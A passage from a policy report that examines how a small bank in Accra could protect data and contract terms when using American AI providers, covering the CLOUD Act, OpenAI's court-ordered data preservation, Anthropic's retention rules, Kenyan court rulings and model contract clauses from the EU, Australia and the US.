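The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out how investigators can get customer data from a provider. They normally get a court warrant to read a customer's files, and they don't have to tell the customer. A subpoena is enough for basic records such as names, session times and payment details. Before a court has approved any disclosure, an agency can also require a provider to preserve data for 90 days, and for another 90 if it asks again.

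A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand for a customer's files if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The provider must file this request within 14 days. A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and its own laws give providers similar rights to object. The court weighs the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider might face, and whether investigators could get the information another way. The provider can normally withhold the data until the court decides.

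Ghana does not appear to have such an agreement, so Anthropic could not use this procedure for the bank in Accra. It could still argue comity, an older principle, preserved by the CLOUD Act, that courts should avoid needless conflict with foreign law. If Anthropic lost and complied, the bank could not sue it in an American court for doing so, because the law protects providers that obey a valid order.

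### What Microsoft told the French parliament

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not, even though Microsoft stores the data in EU data centres. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

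Carniaux's answer followed directly from the CLOUD Act, but it attracted attention because suppliers often present European data centres as protection. He later left Microsoft. At a hearing in May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the committee's chair said the company had dismissed him within days of his testimony. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, replied under oath that his departure was unrelated to the testimony.

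De Bilbao also said that Microsoft had never given a foreign authority data from a French public-sector customer. Arnaud David of AWS went further, saying that no request had led AWS to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Both companies had an interest in reassuring the committee, but their witnesses were under oath, and their evidence suggests that such disclosures are rare. A bank should still plan for one, because the suppliers' record so far doesn't establish that they could refuse a future request.

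The Act's disclosure rules don't limit warrants to serious crimes, so an American prosecutor investigating fraud could seek a bank's files. De Bilbao described the Act more narrowly, as covering serious crimes such as terrorism and child abuse.

Less is known about requests from intelligence agencies. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud told the committee that American law prevents Google from giving details of requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Google can publish only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and he said its French staff know nothing more precise.

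On 23 November 2026 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to counter foreign concerns about the CLOUD Act, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend* (2026).

### The conversations OpenAI had to keep

A private lawsuit can have the same effect as a government request. *The New York Times* and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search users' conversations for evidence. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output data it would otherwise have deleted. Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025).

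OpenAI normally deletes API data and deleted chats within 30 days. According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses that used the API on ordinary terms. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI stores neither prompts nor answers.

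A bank in Accra that used the API on standard terms would therefore have been covered, while a large company with a special agreement would not have been. If the bank had sent 100 loan applications a day, OpenAI would normally have held about 3,000 at a time, and four months without deletion would have added about 12,000.

OpenAI told customers about the court order through a public blog post on 5 June, nine days after the judge confirmed at a hearing that Enterprise was exempt. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that the order also applied to temporary chats, which users might reasonably have expected to disappear. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

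Customers would have had trouble claiming a breach of contract, because OpenAI promises in its retention policy to delete data within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain" it. Most suppliers probably make the same exception.

The exemptions depended on the product, not the customer's country. When asked whether the order violated European privacy law, OpenAI said only that it had to comply while it challenged the order. From 26 September 2025, when the order ended, OpenAI no longer had to keep anyone's new conversations, or any earlier ones from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It still stored some data dating from April to September 2025, apparently from users elsewhere, because the *Times* still wanted it.

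OpenAI has not explained the regional difference, but European data protection law is the most likely reason. If so, strong privacy law can help in an American lawsuit, though European customers had already waited more than four months, and a customer in Ghana would have waited longer.

The publishers wanted to read conversations as well as have them preserved. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reported that OpenAI was resisting an order to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

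### Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable 5

A provider can also change how long it keeps data even when no order requires it to. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping every prompt and answer for at least 30 days. Many business customers had previously used Claude with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse of powerful models can be detected only across many requests, so its safety systems need stored data. This concern is reasonable for a model that can help attack computer networks, but keeping the data also reduces privacy for a bank that sends loan files.

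The storage requirement for Fable 5 applies on every platform that offers the model, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Older Claude models kept their existing settings. A customer with zero data retention had to turn on storage for a separate workspace before it could use the new model, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. On Bedrock, software that forbids storage gets an error when it calls a model that requires it. AWS's *Data retention* says that under the strictest setting, AWS neither stores requests nor shares them with the model's developer, which implies that other settings may allow both. A bank that chose Bedrock to keep its data away from Anthropic should check whether its setting allows sharing before using Fable 5.

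Business customers objected, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic began introducing it in phases in autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

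The change is smaller than the article's headline suggests. In November 2026, Anthropic still listed 30-day retention as the default. Customers need Anthropic's approval for the exception, and Anthropic can withdraw that approval. A bank in a small market might not qualify. It could keep using an older model with no data retention, but only until Anthropic retires that model.

The retention rule also leaves more data for American investigators to request. If an agency asked Anthropic on day 29 to preserve a loan application, and later renewed the request, Anthropic could have to keep the application until day 209 while the agency sought a warrant. Under zero data retention, Anthropic would have no application to preserve.

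### What the Kenyan courts could stop

A dispute in Kenya over sending health records to the US government shows how much a local court can do when data is about to leave the country. The dispute did not involve AI or a corporate recipient.

On 4 December 2025, Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health agreement worth about $2.5 billion, of which the United States would pay $1.6 billion. The agreement would support treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A related agreement covered data sharing. JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) notes that the public was debating the deal before the government released its text.

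The Consumer Federation of Kenya (COFEK) went to court within days. On 10 December the High Court temporarily blocked the parts of the deal that allowed "transfer, sharing or dissemination" of medical data, according to The Standard's *High Court suspends sections of Ruto-Trump health deal*. LEX Africa's *High Court Temporarily Restrains Implementation of Kenya–US Health Framework* (2026) explains that the court acted before hearing the government.

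Nine days later the court suspended the whole agreement in a separate case brought by Senator Okiya Omtatah. The government had argued that the case was premature because the agreement was not binding and had not yet taken effect. The judge in *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary* (High Court of Kenya, 2025) answered that Kenya's constitution also lets people challenge a threatened violation.

The Court of Appeal lifted the wider suspension on 12 May 2026. It gave its reasons in October, warning that patients could die if treatment stopped, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It is unclear whether the narrower order on data stayed in force.

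On 8 December 2026 the High Court annulled both agreements with immediate effect. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) reports that the judge found the government had failed to consult the public, which the constitution requires. The court refused the government's request for a 30-day delay, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026).

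The court could act quickly because the data was still in Kenya and the ministries that would send it had to obey. The court could not have ordered an American agency to return records. COFEK argued in its petition that Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall or oversee data once it was abroad, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026). For the 210 days between the Court of Appeal's order and the final judgment, the government was free to carry out at least part of the deal. If it sent any records in that time, Kenya may not get them back despite the judgment.

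A Ghanaian court could likewise order the bank in Accra to stop sending loan files to an American model. The order would stop the transfers at once, but the bank could no longer use the model, and any files the provider had already stored would remain under American law. The Kenyan ruling was based mainly on how the government made the agreements, so a government that consulted the public properly might be able to sign similar ones.

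### Local data centres and customer-held keys

A hosted model has to process an applicant's accounts unencrypted, so most of the usual remedies protect its customers less than they protect customers that only store files.

| Remedy | What it does for stored data | What it does while the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Local data centre run by an American company** | Gives local authorities access, but does not block an American order | The same, if the model also runs there |
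| **Keys held by the customer** | Leaves the provider with only encrypted files | Nothing, because the model needs readable text |
| **Notice of requests** | Gives the customer time to object, if the law allows notice | Lets the customer stop sending more |
| **CLOUD Act agreement between states** | Gives the provider another ground to object | Nothing |
| **Zero data retention** | Leaves no stored text to hand over | Nothing, and safety filters still read it |

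A data centre in Accra would help the Bank of Ghana inspect the machines and would satisfy a rule that data must stay in the country. To escape the CLOUD Act as well, the bank would need an operator that American companies do not control.

France has built such services. S3NS, run by the French defence company Thales, uses Google's cloud technology but gives Google only an observer's seat, with no vote or veto. Bleu, created by Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's technology in a similar way. Google told the May 2026 hearing that S3NS took five years to build and gain French security approval. Ghana has no company like Thales and a much smaller public sector to pay for the work. AWS's European sovereign cloud, launched in January 2026, has European staff and separate infrastructure but still belongs to Amazon, so an American court might find that Amazon controls the data stored there.

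The model must also run locally. If the bank keeps its loan files in Accra but the model runs in Virginia, an application leaves Ghana each time a loan officer asks the model for a draft. Google and Microsoft told the committee that they offer AI in fully disconnected systems. A bank should ask which models these systems include, because a provider of a closed model may not want to install its weights on someone else's machines.

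Customer-held keys work well for archives. If a bank encrypts its old loan files and keeps the only key, a cloud company that receives a warrant can hand over the files but cannot make them readable. But once the bank sends a file to the model, encryption protects the provider's log only if the bank also holds the key to that log.

AWS says that its Nitro hardware prevents its staff from reading customers' data, and David argued that a company can disclose only data it can technically reach. This protects customers from both snooping employees and court orders. The hardware doesn't stop a model developer's safety software from reading prompts, and Anthropic's classifiers check all traffic, even for customers with zero data retention.

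Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has a similar limit. The bank would control the cloud account that holds the monitoring data, but if the account were with an American cloud company, investigators could send that company the warrant instead. A bank using the system should therefore ask whether it can keep the keys to the stored data outside the cloud company.

### Notice and agreements between states

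De Bilbao said that Microsoft passes data requests on to customers, and that its contractual promise to go to court covers them too. A bank that negotiates a similar clause needs notice within a few days, because a provider has only 14 days to object on the ground the CLOUD Act provides. A court can also forbid the provider from telling the customer, so the clause should require notice as soon as any ban ends.

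The notification clause should cover orders in private lawsuits as well as government requests. A clause limited to government requests would not have helped OpenAI's customers in 2025, because newspapers suing the company had asked for the data. With prompt notice, a customer could have stopped sending sensitive files or asked for zero data retention, but could not have had earlier data deleted.

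A CLOUD Act agreement would be of limited help to Ghana. Its main purpose is to let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's companies. It would give providers the additional ground for objection, and would let them tell a designated Ghanaian authority about an American demand for a Ghanaian customer's files even when a court had ordered secrecy. The Bank of Ghana would benefit if the authority shared that information. But an agreement does not require companies to comply with foreign orders, according to NYU's *DOJ Releases White Paper Addressing Scope & Implications of CLOUD Act*. It also would not have stopped the order in the OpenAI lawsuit.

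Agreements that protect personal data could also limit how long American companies may keep foreigners' data. Ghana would have to persuade the US government to accept such a limit, and a court might still let companies keep data longer as evidence.

OpenAI serves users in the EEA and Switzerland through an Irish company under Irish law, and handles demands for their data separately (OpenAI, 2025). Ghanaian customers can't rely on these Irish contracts. OpenAI's American company serves most users outside the EEA and Switzerland, and discloses data to American authorities when they present a valid subpoena, order or warrant.

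The bank can reduce its exposure without anyone's permission by sending less data. Its own software could calculate an applicant's average monthly sales, debts and number of late payments, and send the model only those figures. The drafts would probably be less detailed, but a court that obtained the prompts would learn little about the applicant. For cases that need the full accounts, the bank could use an open-weight model on its own machines and accept a weaker draft.

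## Who obtains better terms, and how

The bank in Accra can decide on its own to send its provider less data, but it needs the provider's agreement for most other protections. Providers depart from their standard terms for some customers. In the known cases, the customer was usually very large, or the provider changed its terms for many customers at once.

### Evidence from negotiated contracts

*Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (Hon, Millard and Walden, 2012), the first in-depth study of how customers negotiate cloud contracts, drew on interviews with providers, customers and others in the market. Liability and service levels were among the most negotiated terms. This doesn't show that customers usually won on those points, since a term can take a long time to negotiate because the provider refuses to move.

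Small customers struggle to obtain good terms even in the suppliers' home country. The US Treasury's *New Treasury Report Assesses Opportunities, Challenges Facing Financial Sector Cloud-Based Technology Adoption* (2023) warned that the few large cloud companies may have "outsized bargaining power", especially over smaller institutions. Community banks told the Treasury that they often received no details of incidents or outages that affected their systems, according to Finextra's *US Treasury launches cloud services steering committee*. These banks could use American courts and had American regulators, so being foreign is only part of the Ghanaian bank's problem.

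Newer surveys measure how much firms depend on outside AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents its fourth survey, carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), the survey found third-party AI in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems. This figure does not cover the terms the firms obtained. There appear to be no public statistics on how often frontier providers grant inspections or transition periods, or on how much a customer must spend to get either.

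Individual cases only partly show who obtains better terms, and most of them appear earlier in this report. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), adds that AWS, like Microsoft, has promised to contest any order to suspend its services in Europe. Both have also promised compensation if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR.

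| Customer | Scale | What the supplier conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch government | About 300,000 workstations | Microsoft limited its use of personal data and granted audit rights |
| US federal buyers | A national government | OpenAI dropped the immediate payment of unmet minimum commitments and added a refund for discontinued services |
| Customers in Europe | A whole region | Microsoft and AWS promised to contest suspension orders |
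| Anthropic's business customers | Many companies | Anthropic offered storage of monitoring data under the customer's control |

None of these concessions lets a customer inspect a frontier model. The table over-represents large customers because governments publish more of their contracts than private firms do. A small bank may have negotiated a longer notice period without disclosing it.

### What a choice of suppliers can win

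The British trade association techUK argues that sovereignty rests on control and choice. In June, its *Agents of Change* (2026) called for technology providers to be more transparent and for financial firms to map their dependencies and plan for substitutes. A November techUK paper, described in Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026), examines how more competition between AI and cloud suppliers could help financial firms grow.

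Competition helps a customer mainly to get terms that a rival provider already offers. The bank in Accra could ask OpenAI to match Anthropic's 48-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, and ask Anthropic to match OpenAI's narrower grounds for suspension. It would have more trouble getting a transition period this way, because neither company's standard contract includes one.

The bank also needs a credible threat to leave. If a move would take ten weeks, the provider can assume that the bank will stay. A bank that has already tested a second model and obtained the central bank's approval for it could leave within days, so its threat is more credible. The provider might still decide that an account worth $200,000 a year does not justify a special contract.

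### Contract terms written by governments

Governments have drafted AI contract terms that go well beyond providers' published terms. A small buyer can reuse the wording for free, but it lacks a government's purchasing power.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are optional, and the Commission calls them a working document. They let a public body audit the supplier once a year, or when the supplier substantially modifies the system. The supplier must answer questions, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The public body writes the report, may publish the conclusions and sets a reasonable deadline for repairs.

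The payment rule is fairer to customers than the one in Anthropic's data addendum. The buyer pays its own auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. The supplier may not suspend its duties over a fee dispute.

Under the European Commission clauses, the supplier must tell the buyer when it corrects a system that no longer meets the agreed requirements. A bank could use this to deal with harmful updates by writing a minimum level of accuracy into the contract. Suppose the contract requires the model's ratings to match those of experienced loan officers in at least 90 per cent of test cases, and an update lowers the match rate to 84 per cent. The supplier would have to correct the system and inform the bank. Without an agreed minimum, the bank and the supplier would have to argue about whether the change mattered.

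Under the exit terms, the supplier hands over its logs when the contract ends and provides the data sets in a common format on request, but no clause requires it to keep the system running while the buyer moves to a replacement.

These clauses suit a supplier that builds its own system for one buyer. The supplier must hand over the data it used to train the system unless the parties agree otherwise. A software company that builds on Claude does not have that data, and Anthropic is unlikely to agree to supply it. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the Commission's commentary for explaining little about how to put the clauses into practice or combine them with the rest of a contract.

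The *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is a complete contract, with clauses on audits, incident notices, information about the underlying model and help with leaving the service. One optional clause widens the audit to cover the seller's records about the AI system. Another lets the buyer extend its subscription on the same terms by giving ten business days' notice before it expires, so a buyer whose replacement is late could stay a little longer.

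Under the Australian template, terms have no effect if the seller makes a user click "I agree" to them before using the product. This would help a small bank whose staff might accept a new version of the provider's terms without telling the legal department.

Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* describes the clauses as optional for Australian agencies and adaptable to each purchase. Buyers can also put them into other agreements if they tailor the wording, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*.

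In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, published a draft clause that takes a different approach to inspection. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would let the government run its own automated tests on the live system at any time, and would require the contractor to provide the tools to do so. The government would not have to reveal its test questions, so a supplier could not tune the model to pass them.

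The bank in Accra would find this kind of audit much more useful than a tour of a data centre. With written permission, it could run its 500 old loan applications whenever it liked and keep them secret from the provider.

The March draft also required the contractor to make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side before withdrawing the old one. This period would last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. In the earlier example, one loan officer takes about three weeks to compare 500 drafts, so 30 days would be enough, but 15 would be enough only if two officers shared the work.

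| | EU clauses, 2025 | Australian template | US draft, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | Yearly, with interviews and site access | Seller must permit audits, with an optional clause on AI records | Government's own tests at any time, plus documents on request |
| **Incidents** | Notice of corrective action, with no fixed deadline | Duty to notify | Within 72 hours, with daily updates |
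| **Changes** | New documentation after a substantial modification | Information about the underlying model | Within seven days of finding a change that worsens bias or safeguards |
| **Exit** | Data sets and logs | Help with moving out, and return of data | Full data export, and an overlap with the new model |
| **Provider's own terms** | Not addressed | Click-through terms have no effect | The government clause prevails |

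No frontier provider appears to have publicly accepted the EU clauses in full or signed the Australian template unchanged. It is also hard to judge whether providers would accept the American clause, because GSA was still consulting on it in the summer of 2026.

### What the US government gave up

GSA released its March draft after the government's very public breakup with Anthropic, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls it. The draft would have let the government use a model for any lawful purpose and barred the model from refusing requests because of the supplier's policies. It would also have prohibited foreign AI components.

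The industry objected, and GSA published a softer version of its proposed clause on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA removed the government's right to any lawful use and replaced the ban on foreign components with a duty to use American models as much as possible. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that suppliers also gained protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix a breach before the government terminates for cause.

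Some demands survived. The government can still run its own tests without warning, and suppliers must still report incidents within 72 hours and give at least 30 days' notice before adding, replacing or materially changing a model. Pullin and colleagues do not list the overlap between old and new models among the surviving terms, so a bank that wants this protection should copy the March wording.

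Suppliers fought hardest over control of how customers use a model, foreign components and responsibility for other companies. The terms on outside testing and advance notice remained even after the industry complained. A small buyer, such as a Ghanaian bank, that asks for these two terms can at least show that the US government considers them workable, although a provider may refuse the bank a condition that it would accept from that government.

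The American clause could slightly complicate other countries' requests. Under both versions, a contractor must tell GSA if it has modified or configured the AI system to comply with non-American rules. A provider could still adapt a model for Ghana, but if it sells the same system to federal agencies, it might prefer to promise notice and testing to a Ghanaian bank, because neither requires changing the model.

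### Agreements with Rwanda and Australia

A government can also approach a provider as a partner. Anthropic and Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding in February 2026. Under it, government developers receive access to Claude, training and API credits. Anthropic will also support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal mortality. The memorandum incorporates an earlier education agreement, which included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators.

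*Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, published by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the memorandum between the two as a framework for matching AI projects to national priorities. Anthropic's announcement mentions no right for Rwanda to inspect the company, get advance notice of model changes or receive help with leaving. *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?* (Harris, 2026) reported in March that the details of the agreement had not been shared.

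Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?*, calls the memorandum non-binding but argues that Rwanda will still become dependent, because ministries are designing their work around one company's model. Sofi adds that the memorandum does not specify what happens to Rwanda's health priorities if Anthropic's commercial strategy changes. Outsiders would need the memorandum's text to check this claim.

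Rwanda's deal may still be a good one despite the criticism. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Harris that access to advanced models could help African countries avoid falling further behind. Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance objected that training public-sector programmers on one company's tools ties the government to that company. Both could be right, since a health ministry can benefit from a model and still find it hard to stop using it.

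Australia published its own memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, so outsiders can check what a richer country obtained. The memorandum provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and cooperation on research, skills and infrastructure (Australian Government, 2026). It contains no audit, notification or exit right, and both sides state that they do not intend it to have legal effect. They may make separate arrangements later.

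Rwanda may therefore have missed little by signing a memorandum without such rights. The rights belong in the contract under which ministries use the model, which is not public either. If Anthropic's standard terms apply, a ministry that used only free credits might have a liability cap of zero, because the cap depends on the fees a customer has paid. A government could ask for a cap based on the credits' list price instead, so that a donation of $300,000 in credits would set the cap at $300,000.

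### OpenAI's country programme

The programme OpenAI for Countries lets governments adapt OpenAI's models to local languages and needs, and in some cases run them in domestic data centres. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 initiatives under the programme in June 2026. About half involved Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centres, and six were only about education.

It does not let them inspect or modify the underlying systems, according to the study. The researchers used public information about the companies' main programmes, so a confidential contract could grant more rights. They also warn that a country would have "no viable exit" if OpenAI became its only route to frontier AI. The risk is serious for a government that builds everything on one company's models, but much smaller for one that uses ChatGPT in a few schools and keeps other suppliers.

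Small states can sometimes offer something other than money. Iceland traded language data for access in a partnership to preserve Icelandic, according to the study. A country with data that a provider wants could ask for notice of model changes in return, but it would have to ask before handing the data over, because it would have little to bargain with afterwards.

OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in the United Kingdom on its own initiative, so even a large partner cannot assume that a project will continue. Before a smaller government builds anything that depends on such a project, it should have a binding contract that states what happens to its staff, data and services if the company stops.

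### A clause for government-ordered outages

A contract can settle in advance what each side must do when a government orders a model withdrawn. The earlier proposals for suspended fees, a right to leave after ten days and a named substitute would form the core of such a clause. Four further terms would have helped in June:

1. **Fast notice.** The provider tells the customer within 24 hours which models the order covers and, where the law allows, which law it relies on.
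2. **Longer-lasting credits.** Prepaid credits do not expire during the outage. If a bank had $20,000 of credits due to expire on 25 June, a 19-day extension would have kept them valid until 14 July.
3. **A duty to contest the order.** The provider uses the available legal procedures to challenge the order or seek an exemption, as Microsoft and AWS have promised in Europe.
4. **Prompt restoration.** The provider restores each customer's access as soon as the law permits, and first describes any changes to the model.

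The restoration term is meant for cases like Mythos 5, whose foreign users were still waiting for access after the controls had ended. A provider would probably insist on an exception for informal agreements with the government, which could make the promise almost worthless. The bank should accept an exception only for binding orders, or at least require the provider to say when it is using an exception.

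A provider could also satisfy the duty to contest with one letter to the Commerce Department. A more precise clause would require the provider to apply for any available licence within ten days and tell the customer the result. The clause should not require a lawsuit in every case, because a provider may get a faster result by negotiating, as Anthropic did.

### Buying through a cloud company or integrator

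A small bank can buy from a company that has more influence with the provider. Meinhardt and colleagues note that governments may find it more efficient to let a large cloud company negotiate with the chipmaker Nvidia than to negotiate themselves. The same reasoning could apply to models. An integrator, a company that assembles other companies' technology into a finished service, could also sign a contract under Ghanaian law and agree to appear before a court in Accra.

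The integrator could make promises that the provider would not, such as to keep a second model ready, retest the bank's applications after each update and pay compensation for an outage. These promises would suit a bank without its own specialists.

But a Ghanaian judgment against the integrator would not let the bank inspect Anthropic's offices, and the integrator might be unable to pay. An outage would affect all the integrator's customers on the same day. If ten banks each lost the $160,400 in the earlier example, the total would be $1,604,000. A small integrator that had promised full compensation could go bankrupt just when its clients needed it. The bank should ask for insurance or a reserve and check whether either covers losses caused by government orders.

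GSA's March draft made the contractor responsible for every AI company behind the service. Pullin and colleagues observe that some of those companies may have no contract with the government and may not even know they are supporting one. The June version assigns separate duties to a model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider. A bank could do the same on a smaller scale by requiring the integrator to obtain a few specific promises from the developer, above all notice of model changes.

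### Buying together

Joint purchasing gives several customers one negotiator. Australia does this for established software, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix J* lists single-seller contracts with AWS, IBM, Oracle and SAP, among others. A ministry that buys under one of these contracts does not have to renegotiate the main terms.

If 20 Ghanaian banks each spent $200,000 a year, they could offer a provider $4 million in business and split the legal fees.

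The group would have to stay together. If the provider offered three members a discount on its standard terms, the remaining 17 could offer only $3.4 million and would have less bargaining power. The banks also compete with each other, so they should check that competition law allows them to negotiate jointly. The Bank of Ghana could reduce both problems by sponsoring the negotiation and approving only the resulting contract.

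If the group succeeds, its contract could lead the whole banking sector to rely on one model, the kind of shared dependence that worries European supervisors. The group could avoid this by negotiating the same terms with two providers and letting each bank choose, but it would have less business to promise either one. For a small country, that drawback would probably be worth accepting, since the terms would help little in an outage that stopped every bank.

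Ministries can buy jointly more easily than banks because they answer to one government, which can forbid separate purchases. The Dutch example shows how much a central negotiator can achieve. Rwanda already deals with Anthropic across several ministries, so it could ask for one service contract that covers them all.

### A common template for a region

Several countries could require the same terms. Sofi suggests that the African Union use its existing work on AI to set standard terms on model retirement and price continuity, and disclosure rules for companies that work in government health or education. Sofi argues that the union does not need a new treaty to do this, because it endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024.

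With a shared template, a provider would have to study one document for the whole region. The template could also protect a government with little technical expertise, which might not think to ask what happens when the provider retires a model.

A contract template has little effect until someone requires buyers to use it. European financial firms must obtain the contract terms that DORA sets out, but the Commission's model clauses are optional, even in the EU. National central banks and purchasing offices would have to adopt an African template, and their rules already differ between countries, for example between Ghana and Kenya.

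The countries could also settle on terms so weak that they add nothing, or so strict that a provider leaves the whole region. A short template would reduce both risks. It could include 30 days' notice of a model change, a period when both the old and new versions are available, and permission for customers to run their own tests. American purchasers have asked for all three, and none requires a provider to reveal its weights or training data. Countries that want further terms could add them in national annexes.

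Ghana would not have to wait for all 55 members of the African Union, because a few central banks that share a provider could publish the same page of terms and others could join later. Even a small group would learn whether providers accept the wording.

### Borrowing European terms

The bank could also ask for terms that a provider already gives its European customers. Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes the EU's public purchasing clauses as rapidly becoming a source of good practice for private contracts. For a bank, a DORA addendum is usually a better starting point, because it covers outsourcing by financial firms and the provider's lawyers may already have approved one.

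The Ghanaian contract would need to state that the addendum applies as if the bank were an EU financial entity and the Bank of Ghana were its supervisor. Many such addenda apply only to financial entities under EU law and give inspection rights to European supervisors. Without this statement, the provider could accept the addendum and later argue that none of it applied.

The bank must also choose which version of the addendum to adopt. If the contract refers to the addendum "as amended", the bank gains any future improvements but loses protections that the EU or the provider removes. If the contract attaches a dated copy, the terms stay the same until both sides agree to change them. The dated copy is safer for a bank that needs the central bank's approval for each amendment.

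The main objection is that a bank outside Europe would get the same contract terms without a European supervisor to back them up. A provider that refused to honour its addendum with a bank in Dublin would risk questions from regulators and the loss of many customers, whereas a bank in Accra would have a claim for breach of contract, probably before an arbitrator in San Francisco.

Even so, borrowed wording removes a common reason for refusal. A provider that already gives a bank in Dublin 30 days' notice of a change cannot easily claim that it is impractical to send the same email to a bank in Accra. The Accra bank should first ask for the terms that are easiest for the provider to grant, and request on-site inspection separately so that a dispute over inspection does not stop it from getting notice of changes.
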